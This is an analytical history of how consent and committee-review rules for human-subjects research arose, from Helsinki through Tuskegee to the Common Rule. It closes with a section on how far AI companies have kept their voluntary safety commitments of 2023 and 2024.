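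Helsinki is therefore an exception to the idea that a neglected rule stays neglected until a disclosure forces people to adopt it. Doctors from many countries endorsed most of the Code's ideas, and strengthened a few, because they saw a need for rules that fitted their work. But they did this seventeen years after the judgment, and they relaxed the requirement that would have changed hospital practice most.

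The delegates also endorsed standards that the WMA could not enforce. The introduction to the Declaration describes them as "only a guide to physicians all over the world" and leaves legal duties to each country. The WMA could not inspect a hospital, withdraw a grant or punish a researcher. The unanimous vote is therefore weak evidence that the delegates, or the doctors they represented, intended to change how they worked. Harvard had fought the Army's clause, which was a condition of its funding, but no medical school had to negotiate an exemption from the Declaration.

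## The drug law of 1962 and the federal grant rule of 1966

Consent became a general condition of American medical research in two stages. In 1962 Congress required it in tests of new drugs, but let doctors decide when to skip it. In 1966 the Public Health Service (PHS), the federal agency that included the National Institutes of Health (NIH), began giving grants for research on people only if the researcher's institution had a committee to review the study and how the researcher would obtain consent.

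### Thalidomide and the consent clause

Senator Estes Kefauver began hearings on the drug industry in December 1959. He was mainly concerned with high prices, and his bill seemed unlikely to achieve much until the thalidomide story broke in 1962. Doctors in Europe had widely prescribed the drug, which turned out to cause severe birth defects. Frances Kelsey, an official at the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), had held up its approval in the United States because of reports of nerve damage.

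Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market, but *New Rules for New Drugs* (Edgar and Rothman, 1990) reports that about 20,000 Americans had taken it on an "experimental" basis, including 624 reported as pregnant. The drug companies had supplied it mainly to persuade doctors to use it, and they and the doctors kept such poor records that nobody could identify all the recipients.

Senators also learned that patients given experimental drugs did not always know it. Jacob Javits of New York proposed that everyone in a drug trial be told, before receiving the drug, that it had not been shown to be safe. His colleagues refused. Doctors at the time commonly hid a fatal diagnosis from the patient, and senators feared that a doctor would have to reveal it to explain why the patient should try a new drug. Senator John Carroll argued that a strict rule might stop doctors from helping patients in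 an extreme emergency.

Carroll's argument supported an exception for emergencies, like the one for new treatments in the German guidelines of 1931. The U.S. Congress passed a much wider one in the *Drug Amendments of 1962*, which became law on 10 October. Researchers had to certify that they would tell people a drug was investigational and obtain their consent or that of a representative. They could make an exception "where they deem it not feasible" or where, "in their professional judgment", it was against the subject's best interests. The wording did not make clear whether a doctor who skipped consent still had to tell the patient about the drug. Time's *Medicine* column took the exception to cover both telling the patient and obtaining consent.

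The column defended the exception as necessary for double-blind trials, in which neither doctors nor patients know who is getting the drug and who is getting a placebo. This is a weak defence, because a doctor can still tell patients that they may get either one. An industry spokesman said of the result, "The drug industry can live with that." When the FDA later wrote a general consent rule, two commenters wanted to keep the looser standard for drugs, but neither gave an example of a study in which a researcher might reasonably use the exception.

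The clause had some force, because drug companies needed an FDA exemption to supply unapproved drugs for testing, and the exemption depended on the researchers' certificates. But researchers gave the certificates to the company sponsoring the trial, not to the government. The law also applied only to drugs, so it did not cover a surgeon trying a new operation.

### The cancer cell injections in Brooklyn

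In July 1963 doctors injected live cancer cells into 22 elderly patients at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn to study their immune responses. Chester Southam, a cancer researcher at the Sloan-Kettering Institute in New York, ran the study with Emanuel Mandel, the hospital's director of medicine. The PHS and the American Cancer Society paid for it.

Southam had been doing similar research since 1953. According to *Back to WHAT?*, an article on research ethics, he had used about 300 patients with widespread cancer and 300 inmates of the Ohio State Penitentiary. The healthy prisoners rejected the cells within four to six weeks, and the cancer patients within six weeks to three months. Southam therefore had some reason to expect the Brooklyn patients to reject the cells too, but this did not entitle him to hide what he was giving them.

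The doctors told the patients that the procedure was experimental, but did not tell them they would be injected with cancer cells or ask for written consent. Lederer (2022), in *History of Research Ethics*, quotes the explanation that the researchers "did not wish to stir up any unnecessary anxieties" in patients who had a "phobia and ignorance" about cancer. Congress had accepted much the same reasoning a year earlier, when it let doctors skip consent for the patient's own good. That reasoning made no sense in Brooklyn, because the injections were not meant to benefit the patients, and their likely fear of the cells was a reason to ask them first.

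New York's Board of Regents, which disciplined doctors, found both men guilty of "fraud or deceit and unprofessional conduct". It censured them and put them on probation for a year. In 1967 the American Association for Cancer Research elected Southam vice president, and he became its president the following year, as the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments notes. His colleagues evidently did not think deceiving patients disqualified him from leading their field. Albert Neisser had also been able to continue his career after he was fined in 1900.

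### The response at the NIH

In the late 1950s, well before the Brooklyn case, NIH officials looked into adopting the Nuremberg Code or something similar for the research the agency funded. The attempt failed largely because it was hard to devise one code for every kind of biomedical research, according to *The Public Health Service Governing Research Involving Human Subjects* (Frankel, 1972), a history based on agency records and interviews. By tradition, the government also gave grants with almost no conditions. Once researchers had a grant, their only ethical limits for up to seven years were their own standards and any rules at their institution.

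Few institutions had such rules. In 1962 researchers at Boston University, working on an NIH grant, surveyed 86 university departments of medicine. Of the 52 that replied, nine had a written procedure for clinical research, and only two of the nine procedures covered all clinical research. Sixteen departments used special consent forms for research.

James Shannon, the director of the NIH, was becoming uneasy about what researchers were doing. A surgeon at a university hospital had transplanted an animal kidney into a patient without consulting anyone, and Shannon thought the operation had been unlikely to help the patient or produce new knowledge. In late 1963 NIH officials and the staff of the surgeon general, who headed the PHS, began to discuss research on people in more depth. Shannon then asked one of his divisions to study the problem under Robert Livingston, a senior official.

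The Brooklyn case became public while Livingston was preparing his report, and the journal *Science* covered it in February 1964. In the report, dated 4 November 1964, Livingston mentioned the publicity and warned that other "untoward events" were increasingly likely. He also wrote that there was no generally accepted professional code for clinical research. The Nuremberg Code was then seventeen years old, and the World Medical Association had adopted the Declaration of Helsinki five months earlier, but Livingston was right in that neither document governed American practice.

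Even so, Livingston advised the NIH against setting standards, which he thought would probably "inhibit, delay, or distort" research. He preferred that a professional group outside the government write a statement of principles. Shannon found this part of the report "wholly unsatisfactory". He took it to mean that what scientists did with NIH money in their own institutions was not the agency's concern.

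Officials also worried about being sued. In *Fink v. Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital*, a lawsuit over the Brooklyn injections, the hospital demanded that the PHS take over its defence because the agency had helped fund the study. The PHS refused. The parties settled out of court, reportedly for a large sum, so no judge decided how far a funder is responsible for the research it supports. In September 1965 a participant at a meeting of the National Advisory Health Council, which advised the PHS on broad policy, warned that if the Southam case came to court the agency would "look pretty bad by not having any system" for detecting such problems.

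On 15 June 1965 Senator Javits wrote to the surgeon general, Luther Terry, worried that the consent provisions of the 1962 drug law did not cover research that didn't involve drugs. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments thinks this was partly why Terry took an interest in the subject. In September Representative Cornelius Gallagher called for rules to protect people's privacy when federally funded researchers gave them personality tests and questionnaires.

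The officials whom Frankel interviewed said the new policy came mainly from their own growing awareness of the problem. They had an interest in saying so, but their claim has some support, because the kidney transplant was unrelated to the Brooklyn case and Shannon was looking for a remedy before Javits wrote. However, one member of Livingston's group recalled strong resistance to any action by the NIH. The scandal and the lawsuit made inaction look risky, which must have helped Shannon overcome that resistance.

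Shannon put his proposal to the council on 28 September 1965. He said that the existing codes had been written for very specific circumstances and did not apply generally, much as American doctors had long said of the Nuremberg Code. But he still wanted rules for researchers. He argued that a doctor looking for new knowledge may be unable to judge an experiment's ethics objectively, so colleagues should discuss it beforehand.

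The council adopted a resolution along these lines on 3 December. The *New York Times* reported the penalties for Southam and Mandel twelve days later, so the punishment probably influenced the council less than the earlier publicity and the lawsuit did.

### What the order required

On 8 February 1966 Terry's successor, William Stewart, turned the resolution into a binding order. The PHS would not award, renew or continue a grant for research on people unless the institution explained how a committee of the researcher's colleagues would review the work in advance. *Surgeon General's Directives on Human Experimentation* (Stewart, 1966) required the committee to independently assess the subjects' rights and welfare, the methods used to obtain informed consent, and the risks and potential medical benefits.

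An institution that ignored the order could lose its funding, a penalty that neither the Code nor the Declaration of Helsinki carried. By 1970 the NIH provided about 53 percent of federal support for medical research. It awarded more than 11,000 research grants that year, about 30 percent of which involved human subjects.

Shannon recalled very little opposition. Some social psychologists objected because their experiments depended on deceiving people, and other researchers disliked the extra paperwork. But no medical school seems to have resisted as Harvard had resisted the Army's contract clause a few years earlier. One likely reason is that the PHS did not impose the Code or any other set of principles. An institution could keep its own principles as long as a committee applied them and considered the three required matters. Universities also could not easily have replaced the grant money.

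The PHS soon widened the order:

| Date | Change |
|---|---|
| 1 July 1966 | Extended to all PHS grants for research, training and demonstration projects. Institutions had to keep records of committee decisions and evidence of consent, and nobody with a vested interest in a project could review it. |
| 12 December 1966 | Stewart confirmed that the order covered the behavioural and social sciences, but accepted that some tests and questionnaires might not need fully informed consent. |
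| 30 October 1967 | Similar rules for the PHS's own research, including the NIH's. |
| 1 May 1969 | A fuller account of consent, including the subject's right to withdraw it at any time. |
| 15 April 1971 | A similar policy for all grants and contracts of the PHS's parent department that put people at risk. |

The July revision also let an institution submit one assurance covering all its projects, instead of a new one with each application. From November 1966, the PHS refused to consider an application for research on people if the institution had no approved assurance. Officials hoped that committees set up for this purpose would also review research with other funding.

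The order left much to these committees. It did not define informed consent, because the agency's lawyers said there was very little legal precedent. A committee could consist entirely of the researcher's colleagues, who might soon need approval for their own studies. The PHS could still reject a study that looked too dangerous, but Shannon said that his staff could not possibly supervise every case. He thought the agency had done its duty once it was convinced that an institution had an adequate review system.

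These were serious weaknesses, and none of the changes before 1974 had the force of a federal regulation. But before starting a study, researchers at every American university with PHS money now had to show colleagues how they would obtain consent, a requirement officials had imposed without adopting the Code.

### Did Beecher's article cause the order?

On 16 June 1966 Henry Beecher, who had helped Harvard escape the Army's clause, published "Ethics and Clinical Research" in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. He described 22 studies in which researchers had risked their subjects' health or lives, often without telling them of the danger or asking their permission. In one, researchers withheld penicillin from servicemen with streptococcal infections, and 25 of the men developed rheumatic fever. In another, doctors pushed a needle into the left side of the heart of people with and without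 heart disease. He also described the Brooklyn injections and a study at Willowbrook, a New York institution for children with intellectual disabilities, where researchers fed children live hepatitis virus.

Lederer points out that the studies came from mainstream researchers and institutions, and that the subjects included newborns, charity patients, alcoholics and the terminally ill. Beecher wrote that unethical or questionable procedures were "not uncommon". An earlier draft had 50 examples, but he reduced the number for publication. Newspapers and weekly magazines covered the story.

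Edgar and Rothman call the article the "transforming moment" in the control of human experiments. *Trends in the Use of Common Words and Patient-Centric Language*, a study of medical journal titles, goes further and credits it with directly producing federal rules, the first of which it dates to February 1966. The dates make this impossible:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| Late 1963 | Officials begin detailed discussions about research on people |
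| 4 November 1964 | Livingston submits his report |
| 15 March 1965 | The National Heart Institute, part of the NIH, adopts a procedure for hazardous studies |
| 22 March 1965 | Beecher gives a public talk on unethical experiments |
| 3 December 1965 | The advisory council adopts its resolution |
| 8 February 1966 | Stewart issues the order |
| 16 June 1966 | Beecher's article appears |

Edgar and Rothman report an exchange that also counts against their view. After the article appeared, a congressman asked the NIH what it planned to do about Beecher's cases. An NIH official replied that "constructive steps have already been taken" to prevent anything similar in research supported by the PHS.

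Beecher's talk of March 1965 is a more plausible influence. It came almost nine months before the council's vote and may well have added to the pressure on the council. Magazines were also covering the subject. The *New York Times Magazine* ran an article on patients' rights in experiments in July 1965, and on 5 February 1966, three days before Stewart's order, the *Saturday Review* carried a piece on whether new rules were needed.

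It cannot have started the process, though. Shannon had received Livingston's report four months earlier and was already dissatisfied with it. A week before Beecher spoke, the Heart Institute had begun asking institutions to accept responsibility for hazardous procedures in the studies it funded. The order also relied on committees, which Beecher did not favour.

The main procedural change in the wider rules of 1 July 1966 had an administrative cause. On 18 April an NIH official had reported that many institutions were mistakenly sending in one assurance for all their research, and the July revision made that the normal practice. Beecher's article, published two weeks before the revision, could have influenced the rules, but it probably did more to show the public why rules were needed and to make it harder for researchers to get them relaxed.

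### Pappworth and the British committees

British researchers had a national statement on consent before the American order. In July 1964 the Medical Research Council, the main public funder of medical research in Britain, required explicit consent for procedures that would not benefit the subject. According to *Making birth defects ‘preventable’*, a history of British vitamin trials, the council did not require it for experimental treatments, which it regarded as part of patient care. The World Medical Association had made a similar distinction in Helsinki the month before.

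In 1967 the physician Maurice Pappworth published *Human Guinea Pigs*, which described experiments on hospital patients and named the researchers. The Royal College of Physicians issued a report on the review of research that year, and hospitals began to set up ethics committees. *Making birth defects ‘preventable’* attributes the committees to growing criticism of risky experiments done without consent. If that is right, Pappworth deserves much of the credit.

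The sociologist Hedgecoe, in *A form of Practical Machinery*, uses government archives to emphasise the role of the Ministry of Health instead. Hedgecoe's later paper, *Scandals, Ethics, and Regulatory Change in Biomedical Research* (2016), finds that scandals played a minimal part in changing the review system in Britain's National Health Service. That finding concerns how the system developed, so Pappworth may still have helped to start it. Pappworth's book and the college's report came out in the same year, which left little time for the book to prompt the report. But Pappworth had been warning in the press about such experiments since 1962, and those warnings could already have influenced the college.

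## The Tuskegee disclosure and the law of 1974

In February 1966 the Public Health Service (PHS) told universities that it would fund research on people only after committee review. By then, its own doctors had been leaving men with syphilis untreated in Macon County, Alabama, for more than thirty years. Journalists exposed the study in July 1972. Within two years the United States had federal regulations on research with human subjects, backed by an Act of Congress.

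### The study in Macon County

The PHS began the study in 1932 with the help of the Tuskegee Institute, a Black college in the county. It enrolled about 400 Black men who had syphilis and about 200 who did not, for comparison. Most were poor and had little schooling. The doctors did not tell the infected men their diagnosis and spoke instead of "bad blood", a local name for several complaints. The American Scholar's *Tuskegee Truth Teller* says the PHS attracted the men with free meals and burial insurance. The men thought they were receiving medical care, but the doctors wanted to see what untreated syphilis did and planned to follow the men until they died.

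In 1932 the standard treatment was a course of poisonous arsenic and mercury compounds. Charles McCarthy, who joined the legislative office of the NIH in 1971, suggests in an oral history, HHS's *Charles McCarthy*, that missing this treatment may not have been so bad. Jay Katz, who sat on the panel that later investigated the study, thought otherwise. His *Reservations About the Panel Report on Charge I* quotes senior PHS doctors who wrote in 1932 that adequate treatment gave a practical, if not complete, guarantee against the disease's late damage.

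Penicillin, a far better treatment, was plentiful by the mid-1940s, but the investigators did not offer it. Katz found that they had deliberately obstructed some men's chances of getting treatment, and he concluded that lack of treatment had markedly reduced the life expectancy of at least forty men. But he considered the merits of each drug beside the point, because the men had never had the chance to decide whether to accept treatment. Some might have exercised their right to refuse it.

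The PHS did not hide the study from other doctors. Mead Jasperse and Kelly (2023) note in *Contextualizing Contemporary Research Ethics Policies and Practices in Significant Historical Events* that the researchers published results about every five years from 1936. In an early report, one investigator called the large number of untreated Black patients "an unusual opportunity". Albert Neisser had also published his Breslau syphilis experiment, and his colleagues had likewise raised no public objection before a newspaper did.

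The Macon County study was in its fifteenth year in 1947, when Andrew Ivy told the Nuremberg judges that American researchers already worked by rules like theirs, and it continued for another 25 years. Katz thought the testimony from the American Medical Association's representatives implied that such a study would be intolerable anywhere in the civilised world.

### Outside the agency's own rule

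Katz complained that nobody reviewed the syphilis study in 1966, although it was being run within the surgeon general's own department. Strictly, the 1966 order did not require a review, because it covered grants to outside institutions and the study was the PHS's own work. The PHS extended similar rules to its own research in October 1967, but the study continued for nearly five more years.

A weakness in the 1967 policy may explain this. Katz, Brown and colleagues point out in *Report on Charge III*, the panel's review of federal policy, that the 1967 policy did not require committees to keep checking a study after approving it. Investigators had to report significant changes and any problems that emerged. The investigators in Macon County planned no changes and saw no problems, so they had little reason to put a study from 1932 before a committee. The PHS's written guidelines for its own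 research, dated May 1969, called the welfare of the individual "paramount" and forbade seriously risky experiments that could not benefit the subject, which on any fair reading included this study.

### Peter Buxtun's complaints

Peter Buxtun, a young PHS employee in San Francisco, objected to the study in a 1966 letter to the part of the PHS that ran it, now the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). In 1967 officials summoned him to Atlanta and berated him for impertinence, according to The Standard's *Syphilis study whistleblower Peter Buxtun dies at 86*. Few of his colleagues saw anything wrong with the study. In 2022 a CDC official, Ted Pestorius, said that the American medical community had "completely accepted" it.

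In 1969 the CDC convened a panel of outside experts to consider whether to continue the study. One of the five reviewers argued repeatedly that there was a moral obligation to treat the men. The others decided that treatment would not help them and that the study should go on. Katz, who quotes from a longer transcript than the rest of the investigating panel used, found that the reviewers were partly worried about bad publicity. They were reassured that, given good relations with the local medical society, "there would be no need to answer criticism".

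The 1969 meeting is strong evidence against relying on professional review alone. The reviewers knew that the men were untreated, heard one of their own members object on moral grounds, and had the standing to stop the study. But nobody in the room represented the men, and the agency running the study had chosen the reviewers.

Buxtun left the PHS and went to law school. In 1972 he gave documents to Edith Lederer, a journalist in San Francisco, who passed them to Jean Heller of the Associated Press. CDC officials answered Heller's questions frankly, as EBSCO's *Newspaper Breaks Story of Abuses in Tuskegee Syphilis Study* recounts, which suggests that they still did not expect a scandal. The *Washington Evening Star* ran her story on 25 July 1972, and the *New York Times* put it on its front page the next day. The government then ended the study, six years after Buxtun's letter, although officials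 had learned nothing new about it in that time except how the public would react.

### Willowbrook and the other scandals

The Tuskegee story came after several others. The longest-running was about hepatitis research at Willowbrook State School on Staten Island, which Henry Beecher had criticised in 1966. The paediatrician Saul Krugman began the research in 1955 and infected hundreds of children with virus taken from other people's faeces. In *The Willowbrook Hepatitis Studies Revisited*, Krugman (1986) acknowledges two decades of "considerable controversy" over its ethics.

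Krugman's defence was that hepatitis was so common at the school that the children would have caught it anyway, and that he had their parents' consent. The prevalence of hepatitis was a reason to make the school safer and did not entitle a doctor to infect anyone. The parents' consent is also doubtful, since a family that could not cope at home was in a poor position to refuse. According to Mead Jasperse and Kelly, there is reason to think that parents believed agreeing to the research could get their children past Willowbrook's long waiting list, and that they may not have fully understood the risks.

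In 1971 a British doctor, Stephen Goldby, wrote to the *Lancet* that the work was "unjustifiable" because it could not benefit the children. The journal's editors agreed, but the editors of the two leading American medical journals defended Krugman, according to the Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments. The *New York Times* and the *Wall Street Journal* covered the dispute in March 1971.

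*The Overlooked Father of Modern Research Protections*, the philosopher Carl Elliott's Hastings Center account of the 1974 law, begins in January 1972, when a doctor appeared on ABC television to expose the terrible conditions at Willowbrook. Soon afterwards Martha Stephens, an English professor in Cincinnati, organised a press conference against a Pentagon-funded study in which doctors had given cancer patients whole-body radiation. The study had already come up in 1971, at hearings that Senator Edward Kennedy, chair of the Senate's health subcommittee, held on whether to set up a national commission on the ethics of medical advances.

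None of these stories led to a federal law before Tuskegee. Krugman could point to parents' signatures, and the Cincinnati patients had cancer that doctors could claim to be treating. The government had no comparable excuse in Macon County. McCarthy recalls that his superior dropped about twenty pounds of documents on his desk and told him to write the government's defence. After reading for two days, he concluded in half a page that the government had no defence and could only promise to prevent a repetition. By his account, the memo reached the head of the department unchanged.

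### The 1971 guide and the panel's verdict

The PHS's parent department, the Department of Health, Education, and Welfare (DHEW), already had a policy that was supposed to prevent such research by the institutions it funded. In December 1971, eight months after adopting the policy, DHEW (1971) published an explanatory guide that officials called the "yellow book". It listed six elements of informed consent:

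- a fair explanation of the procedures, identifying any that were experimental
- a description of the discomforts and risks
- a description of the expected benefits
- an account of alternatives that might be better for the subject
- an offer to answer questions
- a statement that the subject could withdraw at any time

The guide also banned consent forms in which subjects gave up their legal rights. Institutions still had to choose their own statement of principles, and an appendix offered many options, including the Nuremberg Code, the Declaration of Helsinki, and codes for nurses, social workers and anthropologists. A committee could drop any of the six elements of consent if the risk was minimal and full consent would ruin an important study. The department could end a grant for serious breaches, and it could question an institution's right to future money.

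The department did little to enforce this. McCarthy says that the responsible NIH office had four people, who also had many other duties, and that its head, Donald Chalkley, relied mostly on angry handwritten letters to universities.

After Heller's story, DHEW's assistant secretary for health appointed an outside panel to investigate the study and the policy. The panel condemned the study. Katz went further in his separate opinion, writing that the investigators had "exploited, manipulated, and deceived" the men. He also criticised his own profession, whose medical societies and journals had mostly ignored the affair. The one lengthy editorial he found, in the *Southern Medical Journal*, cleared the study and blamed an "irresponsible press".

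In the panel's policy report, a subcommittee chaired by Katz called committee review an important advance but found the standards too vague to guide anyone. To show this, the subcommittee asked how a committee would have judged the syphilis study under the rules of the day. The rules did not settle whether researchers should choose poor and uneducated subjects, or how soon researchers had to tell subjects about a new drug such as penicillin. Committees worked in isolation and published nothing, so each had to answer the same questions for itself. Subjects often consented "in form alone and not in substance".

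Katz and colleagues wanted Congress to create a permanent National Human Investigation Board with authority over all federally supported research, including the Pentagon's. They insisted that the board be independent of DHEW, because a department that both conducts and pays for research cannot judge it dispassionately. The syphilis study and the Army's chemical tests were good evidence for this argument.

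### The bills in Congress

Two senators introduced bills in 1972, soon after the disclosure, and again in 1973. Jacob Javits, whose consent proposal had been weakened in the drug law of 1962, wanted to turn most of DHEW's existing policy into law. Hubert Humphrey proposed an independent federal board that would write rules, review research and stop studies it found unacceptable. The Advisory Committee on Human Radiation Experiments compares this board to the Securities and Exchange Commission. In 1973 Walter Mondale proposed a study of the ethical, social and legal aspects of medical research. Kennedy held hearings on the Tuskegee study that February and March.

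Elliott writes that Humphrey's board failed because the medical establishment vigorously opposed regulation. McCarthy gives an account from inside the government. He remembers the proposal for a powerful regulatory agency as Kennedy's, but he also says Kennedy's staff were combining several senators' bills, so he may be describing a later version of Humphrey's idea. The NIH did not want another agency regulating it, so its officials turned to Paul Rogers, who chaired the House health subcommittee, and Rogers introduced a bill for a commission that could only give advice. Kennedy then offered to drop his own bill and support Rogers's if the department issued regulations.

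The agency whose conduct had caused the scandal helped to defeat the proposal for outside control. Its officials had a reasonable argument that a central board might delay thousands of harmless studies. But under the proposal from Katz's subcommittee, local committees would have continued to approve individual studies, with clearer rules and a right of appeal.

| Proposal | Main supporters | Result |
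|---|---|---|
| Give DHEW's existing policy legal force | Javits | Achieved in 1974 |
| Independent board with power over federal research | Humphrey; Katz and colleagues | Failed |
| National commission to study research ethics | Mondale, Kennedy, Rogers | Passed as a temporary advisory body |
| Publication of important committee decisions | Katz and colleagues | Not adopted |
| Insurance for injured subjects, whoever was at fault | Katz and colleagues | Not adopted |
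| Advisers to help subjects decide whether to take part | Katz and colleagues | Not adopted |

Ivy had proposed similar insurance in 1946, also without success.

### The regulations and the Act

DHEW issued its regulations on 30 May 1974. McCarthy was one of three officials who drafted them, two of whom would not speak to each other. He remembers the secretary waiving the usual steps, including public comment, to get them out quickly. He must be wrong about public comment, because the department had published its proposal on 9 October 1973. He calls the regulations "full of shortcomings", but Kennedy accepted them.

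Under the regulations, nobody could use a DHEW grant or contract for research that put people at risk until an institutional committee had reviewed and approved it. DHEW's *Protection of Human Subjects* (1974) says in its preamble that the regulations codified, "with some changes", a policy already in the department's grants manual.

The Senate approved the final text of the National Research Act on 27 June 1974 by 72 votes to 14, according to Voteview, a database of congressional votes. President Richard Nixon signed it on 12 July. The Act required institutions applying for research money under the Public Health Service Act to have review boards, and gave DHEW 240 days to issue regulations. DHEW already had such regulations, so it readopted them in March 1975 with the new Act as their legal basis.

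The Act also created an eleven-member National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects. Its supporters had first proposed a permanent body, but in a compromise Congress gave it less than three years, according to an anniversary essay from The Hastings Center. Congress also gave it an unusual power by requiring the secretary to publish his reasons if he rejected a recommendation. McCarthy thinks this is why officials did not quietly shelve the commission's work, as they had done with the work of earlier advisory bodies.

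Elliott calls the Act a "watered-down political compromise", but still a significant improvement. Because DHEW did not pay for the Army's chemical tests, which continued until 1975, the Act did not cover them. The regulations also did not cover studies like the one in Macon County. CDC's *Effects on Research* says that since 1974 researchers have needed consent for studies that the department carried out or funded, but the regulations as written applied only to grants and contracts. The PHS's own research therefore remained under the internal policy that had failed to stop the syphilis study.

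### Disclosure or existing policy?

Many accounts attribute the Act to the Tuskegee disclosure. The National Academies call the disclosure's aftermath perhaps the most significant event in forcing a more uniform system of protection. The dates are consistent with this, since Javits and Humphrey filed their first bills within months of Heller's story and in response to it. Without the disclosure, DHEW would have had no reason to appoint the panel. Kennedy could demand regulations because the department could not defend its record.

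But the rules predated the disclosure. *HEW Proposed Policy on the Protection of Human Subjects*, a law review note from 1975, traces the department's regulations to the three matters that committees had to consider under the 1966 order. By 1973 more than 700 American institutions had set up committees. The sociologist Bernard Barber and his colleagues estimated that 85 percent of the committees they surveyed reviewed all clinical research at their institutions, including studies without federal money. In 1971, also before the disclosure, the FDA adopted similar rules for trials of new drugs.

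The rules of 1974 took their content from the earlier policy and became law that year because of the disclosure. Nearly everything that passed had been in force, or under discussion in Congress, before July 1972. The proposals that would have taken power away from researchers and their funders failed, despite months of front-page coverage.

It is harder to say how much the legal form mattered. A university that broke the rules risked losing its grants under both the 1971 guide and the 1974 regulations. But officials could rewrite a grants manual whenever they liked, and the office in charge had been too small to enforce it. The disclosure gave officials such as McCarthy and Chalkley a reason to strengthen that office. Without the disclosure, the policy would probably have kept spreading among universities while the department went on exempting itself from outside scrutiny.

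Other controversies built support for the Act. A New York congressman had sent every member of Congress photographs of experiments on aborted fetuses and wrongly said the NIH was funding the experiments. The uproar led to a temporary ban on federally funded fetal research, which became part of Rogers's bill and gave opponents of abortion a reason to support the bill.

### The Belmont Report and the Common Rule

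The commission's best-known work came from a late addition to the bill. McCarthy says that Rogers's staff asked him one afternoon for a list of the commission's duties, and that just before the deadline he added a study of the principles underlying research ethics. That study became *The Belmont Report*, which DHEW published in April 1979. It sets out three principles: respect for persons, which requires informed consent; beneficence, which requires researchers to weigh risks against benefits; and justice, which concerns who bears the burdens of research and who gains from it. In the syphilis study, poor Black men had borne the burdens of producing knowledge that others would use.

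In *The Belmont Report*, the commission asked the department to adopt the whole text as policy. McCarthy, who later worked in the office that oversaw research protections, says his colleagues put it into practice by recommending it to institutions when they applied for approval of their review systems. Institutions could choose the Declaration of Helsinki or another code instead, but he says only two or three did. The Nuremberg Code had been on the department's list since 1971, but no official had promoted it this way.

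In January 1981 the department, by then called Health and Human Services (HHS), revised its regulations in light of the commission's work and extended them to research it conducted itself. Studies like the one in Macon County finally came under the same rules as university studies. The FDA issued matching rules for tests of the products it regulates, whoever funded the tests.

Other federal agencies kept setting their own rules for another decade. On 18 June 1991, after proposals in 1986 and 1988, more than a dozen departments and agencies adopted the HHS rules as a shared policy, known as the Common Rule, which took effect on 19 August (*Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects*, Federal Register, 1991). The American consent requirement is usually dated to 1974. That is right for research funded by the health department, the largest funder of medical research, but 17 years too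 early for much of the rest of the government.

The Common Rule, like the order of 1966, applies only to research that receives federal money. If a company pays for its own research and is not testing a product that the FDA regulates, federal rules do not require it to obtain consent or committee review, though state law or its own policies may. In 2002 two members of the House of Representatives introduced a bill to extend the protections to all research on human subjects, but Congress did not pass it.

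## AI companies' safety pledges and the laws that followed

Universities accepted committee review in 1966 largely because the government could withhold their grants. The companies that train the most capable AI models, known as frontier developers, get their money mainly from investors and customers, so officials had no similar leverage over them. Governments first asked for voluntary commitments, public promises that no law enforces. A little over two years after the first of these, California passed a law that made some of the promises binding.

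### The promises of 2023 and 2024

On 21 July 2023 seven companies, including OpenAI, Google, Meta and Anthropic, made eight commitments to President Joe Biden's administration. Eight more joined that September, according to the White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023), and Apple followed in July 2024. The companies promised to:

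- have their own staff and outsiders attack their models to find dangerous behaviour, known as red-teaming
- share information about risks with governments and each other
- protect their unreleased model weights, the numbers a model learns in training, which a thief could use to run it
- reward outsiders who report flaws
- help people recognise AI-made sound and images
- publish what their models can and cannot do
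- study the risks to society
- use AI on major problems such as climate change and cancer

The July text covered only models more powerful than those already available, such as OpenAI's GPT-4, so a company could sign without changing the products it already sold. PBS's *White House sets AI safeguard agreements* (2023) noted that some commitments called for outside oversight but did not specify who would audit the companies or hold them accountable. The Nuremberg judges also did not specify in the Code who would check that researchers followed it or hold them accountable.

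No incident prompted these promises. Their preamble, reproduced in Digital Watch's *Voluntary commitments from leading artificial intelligence companies* (2023), refers to protecting the country from "potential risks". The Nuremberg judges and the Prussian minister of 1900, by contrast, wrote their rules after people had been hurt.

In November 2023, at a summit at Bletchley Park in England, four developers agreed to let governments test their models before release. By late April 2024, three of the four had not yet given Britain's AI Safety Institute pre-release access, according to a Politico report cited in Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit*.

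The next summit produced a more demanding promise. On 21 May 2024, sixteen companies signed the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), and the number later rose to twenty. Each company promised to decide in advance what level of risk was intolerable, and "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if it could not keep the model's risk below that level. Each also promised to publish a safety framework explaining which dangerous capabilities it tests for and what it will do if it finds them. These commitments, too, were about risks that future models might pose.

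Twelve of the twenty signatories published a framework. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) names six that had not, including the French company Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) puts the number at eight, which fits the totals better. Publishing a framework is the easiest part of the Seoul promise to keep and to check, but about 40 percent of the companies had not done it a year and a half later.

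### Which promises the companies kept

*Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) is the most thorough study of the 2023 commitments. The researchers divided the eight commitments into 30 points and gave each of the sixteen companies a yes or no on every point, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. Two of the researchers scored each point separately, agreed on 76 percent of the scores, and settled the rest in discussion with their colleagues.

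The average score was 53 percent. OpenAI scored highest with 83 percent, followed by Anthropic with 80. Apple scored lowest with 13 percent, though it had signed only five months before the cut-off date. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the leading developers, took the top six places.

The companies scored lowest on protecting model weights, with eleven of the sixteen scoring zero. The paper gives the average as 17 percent in its abstract and 22.9 percent in its results. Only the lower figure is possible, because none of the other five companies scored above two-thirds.

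This low score is weaker evidence of broken promises than it looks. The companies had not promised to publish their security measures, and describing them in detail could help a thief. Some of the signatories also develop few models of their own. The scores for rewarding outsiders who report flaws are stronger evidence. The average was 34 percent, and eight companies scored zero. A company has no reason to keep such a scheme secret, because it only works if outsiders know about the reward.

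Only OpenAI and Anthropic could show that they shared non-public information with the government. The highest average, 92 percent, was for marking AI-made sound and images, but it included companies that make neither. The average was 84 percent among the eight companies that make either one. All sixteen companies published what their models could do, which also helps advertise the models.

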